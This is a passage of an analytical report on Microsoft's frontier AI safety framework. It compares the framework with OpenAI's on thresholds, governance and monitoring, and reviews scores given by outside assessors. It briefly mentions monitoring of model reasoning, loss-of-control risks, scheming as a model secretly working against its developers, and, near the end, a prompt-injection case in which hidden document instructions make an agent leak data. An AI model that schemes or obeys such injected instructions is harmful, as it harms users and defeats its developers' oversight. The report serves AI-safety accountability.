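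OpenAI monitors its models' actions and reasoning during training, testing and internal use, whereas Microsoft no longer commits to monitoring reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the activity it monitors.

### Words or numbers?

Nearly all the companies describe their thresholds in words. METR names xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, as exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft argues that descriptions in words allow flexibility while the science is young. OpenAI also cautions that a high score does not prove that a model has reached a threshold, though some tests can show that it has not.

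The argument against describing thresholds only in words is that outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed one. If they say a model gave "meaningful" help, Microsoft can always answer that it did not, although the governments behind the Seoul commitments asked for enough precision to settle such questions. The EU Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, requires "measurable" risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

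Microsoft's framework still lacks thresholds for loss of control and manipulation. OpenAI goes a little further in its legal document, where it describes three tiers for loss of control, most of them exploratory, and mentions a provisional tier for manipulation without describing it. OpenAI calls that document a public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the Code, so Microsoft may also have more detailed, unpublished criteria.

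Companies can be more precise without relying entirely on scores. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words but decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached one. One of its definitions of critical self-improvement requires a model to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. Microsoft's critical threshold for autonomy refers to automating AI research at "a fraction" of the cost of human labour but doesn't specify the fraction.

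OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Microsoft's framework has no equivalent rule. One of its headings includes the term "safety buffer", but the text beneath does not define it.

These additions would make Microsoft's ratings easier to check while leaving room for judgement. But numbers help outsiders only if the company publishes both the limit and the result, and Microsoft's promise to publish results has exceptions.

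### Who decides

At both Microsoft and OpenAI, executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises them, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Microsoft doesn't identify who writes the recommendation its executives receive.

OpenAI's employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. That gives them a chance to notice a poor decision. Microsoft's framework doesn't include this right.

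Neither company promises independent testing of every frontier model, and each decides for itself when to involve outsiders. OpenAI involves them if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

### A cloud company's framework

Microsoft relies heavily on its general responsible-AI programme for risks outside the framework. Other companies also divide their rules, but in different ways. OpenAI handles political persuasion mainly through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Cohere and NVIDIA cover illegal discrimination in their frameworks, while Microsoft leaves it to its general programme. Microsoft's approach keeps its framework focused on extreme risks, but readers have to look elsewhere for many of the rules that apply to its products.

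Microsoft also runs the data centres where it trains and deploys its models, so it can protect the hardware, the model and the finished product without depending on another cloud company. Google and Amazon have the same advantage. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's infrastructure in 2023, so it had to rely on Microsoft for part of its security.

As a cloud provider, Microsoft also sells other developers' models, but its framework covers them only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them. If Microsoft offered an unmodified GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would provide the critical rating and the main safeguards, and Microsoft would review the model under its general programme. Microsoft could sell the model without bringing its rating down to medium, a step the framework would require for one of Microsoft's own models.

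## How have outside assessors rated it, and what is known of its use?

Three outside assessors have graded Microsoft's framework or its wider safety work, and their grades range from middling to very poor. They measured different things, so the grades are hard to compare. Much less is public about how Microsoft applies the framework to its own models.

### SaferAI's study of the text

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions:

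- risk identification, or how a company finds out which dangers its models might pose;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it accepts and how it turns that into thresholds;
- risk treatment, or which safeguards it uses and how it checks that they still work;
- risk governance, or who makes the decisions and who checks them.

On each criterion, 0% means the text doesn't mention the topic, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 25% that it partly covers it and 50% that it covers it moderately well. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may").

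| Dimension | Microsoft | Median of the twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 24% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Microsoft tied with Amazon for sixth place. All the companies scored low, partly because the criteria are deliberately ambitious. A company that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would still get only 51%.

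### Where Microsoft lost and gained points

Microsoft scored 7% for risk identification, tied with Cohere and Naver for the lowest of the twelve. In its framework, the company tracked three dangers and did not explain why it left out manipulation and loss of control. It also described no search for dangers beyond those three and no step-by-step method for working out how a model could lead to harm.

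On risk analysis, Stelling and colleagues found that the framework does not state the maximum risk Microsoft would accept, and that its thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful". Microsoft defends such wording as flexible, but they argue that a numerical threshold need not be rigid, and that Microsoft could publish the tests and limits it uses now and improve them later. They gave the promise to pause development 25%, calling it a clear commitment but asking for measurable conditions that would trigger a pause. The four best companies on this criterion got 50%.

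Microsoft did better on safeguards, especially against theft of a model's weights, where its 49% was second only to Amazon's 74%. That score combines 75% for describing its security measures and linking them to risk levels with 10% for showing that they would be strong enough. Microsoft does promise to simulate thefts, but simulations would provide evidence only after the measures are in place, and the criterion requires an argument in advance.

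Microsoft also scored 75% each for matching its testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers and for repeating its tests every six months. Its safeguards against misuse scored only 25%, because Microsoft lists them without saying which apply to which danger or risk level. The same list covers a model that could help attack a power grid and one that could automate AI research.

In governance, Microsoft had the highest score for internal audit (50%) and for describing its governance structure (90%). It scored zero both for having a committee to advise executives on risk and for having people with a duty to challenge them.

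Some of these marks look generous. Microsoft got 75% for naming who is responsible for each risk, based on a passage that refers to its unnamed "Executive Officers" but doesn't assign particular risks to particular people.

### Would the 2026 version score higher?

SaferAI scored the 2025 version. Its study quotes the 10^26 FLOP trigger, the list of three tracked capabilities and the promise to discuss improvements every six months, all of which Microsoft changed in February 2026. The study appeared after that revision, which fills several of the gaps SaferAI identified.

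| Gap in the 2025 version | SaferAI's score | What the 2026 version adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search for unknown risks | 0% | Open-ended red teaming, literature reviews and incident monitoring | Who does this, and with how much time and access |
| No method for modelling risks | 0% | Risk models covering scenarios, attackers and technical obstacles | A precise method and the models themselves |
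| No reason for excluding some dangers | 0% | Loss of control and manipulation join the list | Thresholds for either |
| No procedure for incidents | 0% | Investigations, reports to regulators and reviews afterwards | Deadlines and named decision-makers |
| Little involvement of outside evaluators | 10% | Experts independent of the model's developers decide when to use them | A duty to use them for every frontier model |
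| No explicit role for the board | 10% | A reference to "board oversight" | Which committee is responsible and what it can decide |

These additions would probably raise the total only a little. Suppose SaferAI moved Microsoft from 0% to 50% on both the internal search for unknown risks, which carries 3.5% of the total weight, and the method for modelling risks, which carries 2.8%. The gain would be:

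0.5 × (3.5 + 2.8) ≈ 3.2 points

That would take Microsoft to about 21%, level with Meta. Microsoft would probably lose some of that gain because it no longer repeats the deeper assessment every six months. Testing frequency makes up 1.25% of the total score, so a fall from 75% to 25% on that criterion would lower the total by about 0.6 percentage points.

### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues judged only the published frameworks, so their scores would be too low for a company with strong but undocumented practices and too high for one that ignores its promises. For example, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share such results.

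They also checked whether a process exists on paper, without judging its quality. A company could set its danger threshold far too high and still earn credit for having one. They place Microsoft outside the leading group of developers, and add that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Microsoft's unconditional promise to pause may be an example, because the company had few models that could trigger a pause when it made the promise.

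Scoring also involved judgement. One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score. Some inconsistencies remain, such as Microsoft's governance score, which is 24% in the main results but 27% in an appendix, mostly because the appendix table lists internal audit at 75% instead of 50%. The higher figure would raise Microsoft's overall score to about 19%.

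SaferAI is not fully independent either, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. It discloses this, and removing G42 would leave the median at 18%. Three of the study's six authors also co-wrote the paper that supplied the criteria, so the results depend on one group's view of good risk management. The study gives the reasons for every score, so readers who disagree with that view can still use the findings.

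The study concludes more broadly that current frameworks are better for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. This describes Microsoft's document well. Microsoft calls it flexible and expects to revise it significantly over time, which makes sense for a young field. But California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and vague promises make that harder to settle.

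### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, looked beyond the frameworks to public information about what companies do. As of 13 July 2025, Microsoft scored 3%, the same as xAI and ahead of only DeepSeek, at 1%. Anthropic led the seven companies with 27%.

The 3% says little about the framework, as the sum behind it shows.

| Category | Weight | Microsoft's score | Points |
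|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 0.27 |
| Preventing scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) | 21% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 15% | 2.10 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| Planning | 6% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.85 |

Almost three-quarters of Microsoft's points come from safety research, which covers published work and help for outside researchers. A company could earn those points without a framework.

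The risk assessment row is more relevant because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's score of 1% suggests that Stein-Perlman could find almost no public sign of such testing five months after the company published its framework. The zeros for misuse and security are harder to interpret, because those categories concern preparation for models that could cause catastrophic harm or greatly speed up AI research. A company without such models has less reason to have finished preparing for them.

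Stein-Perlman tells readers to trust the scorecard's words more than its numbers, since the weights and many of the scores are judgement calls. In a later version of the scorecard, Microsoft's research score fell to 13%, so its total would be 3% if the weights stayed the same. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 version of the framework or MAI-Thinking-1.

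### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The earliest grades came from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that checked whether the sixteen Seoul signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework. It announced the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline it used for that promise. Ten of the sixteen had publicly failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitment, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, so Microsoft's grade was a B- or lower.

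The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, and named Microsoft and OpenAI as examples. SaferAI later made much the same criticism of Microsoft's wording. The tracker's author advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. He or she described them as one opinionated view of the commitments as written, and of their implementation where there was evidence. Microsoft's framework was less than two weeks old at the time, so there was very little implementation to assess.

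The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a prominent scorecard, did not include Microsoft in its December 2025 edition. The index uses 33 indicators and covers companies' safety practices well beyond their frameworks.

### Evidence of the framework in use

The best evidence that the framework is being used would be a published rating for a particular model, with the test results behind it. The MAI-Thinking-1 release does not provide this, because Microsoft AI left out structured tests for dangerous capabilities.

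That decision could still comply with the framework, because the model may have fallen outside the screening rules or shown no frontier capabilities. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the screening result or explaining why no screening was necessary.

Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, but the ratings come from the deeper assessment, so a model that stops at the screening stage has no rating to publish. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a model that Microsoft screened and cleared from one that it never screened. Smaller models built for efficiency, such as those in Microsoft's Phi family, may never enter the process.

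Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also limited what there was to test. Until the companies revised it in October 2025, the contract kept Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. A lack of ratings from the framework's first months would therefore be weak evidence of neglect. The contract is a weaker explanation for a lack of later ratings, since Microsoft is now free to build more capable models.

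### What Microsoft's own reporting adds

The main public account of Microsoft's practice is its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 1 September 2026. According to the report, between July 2025 and June 2026 Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its term for uses of AI that need extra scrutiny, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

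These figures show that Microsoft has the staff and routines to review AI before release, which makes it more plausible that the company could carry out the framework. But they mostly describe its general responsible-AI programme. About 30% of the Sensitive Use cases, for instance, came from employees who build custom systems for customers. The totals do not show how many models Microsoft screened under the framework, or how often a review delayed or stopped a release. They also end in June, two months before the public preview of MAI-Thinking-1.

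Microsoft lists its update of the framework "to address loss of control risks" among the year's achievements, although the update set no thresholds for those risks. Microsoft made more concrete progress on its products. It developed new ways to map threats to AI agents and taught them in workshops that drew more than 3,000 engineers. It also released an open-source tool that turns a customer's written rules for an agent into repeatable tests. This work can make agents safer to use, but it does not give Microsoft's executives a way to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

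Microsoft also describes a general move from one-off assessments to "continuous governance", because agents combine models, tools and permissions in ways that change over time. This is a good reason to monitor products after release, but it fits poorly with the decision to repeat deeper assessments only after a material change. If risks can emerge from how people connect and use a model, Microsoft may not notice a material change until after it has happened.

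### Work with government institutes

Government testers could provide some of the missing independent evidence. Microsoft says that, to strengthen its evaluations, it has invested in working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI, and with AI safety and security institutes elsewhere.

Microsoft has begun research with the US centre on detecting techniques that compromise agents' workflows. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a document so that an agent reading it leaks data. Better detection would help protect Microsoft's customers, and it is relevant to cyberattacks, a risk the framework covers. But outsiders would need an independent test of a Microsoft model before release to get a rating they could compare with Microsoft's own, and this joint project is not such a test.
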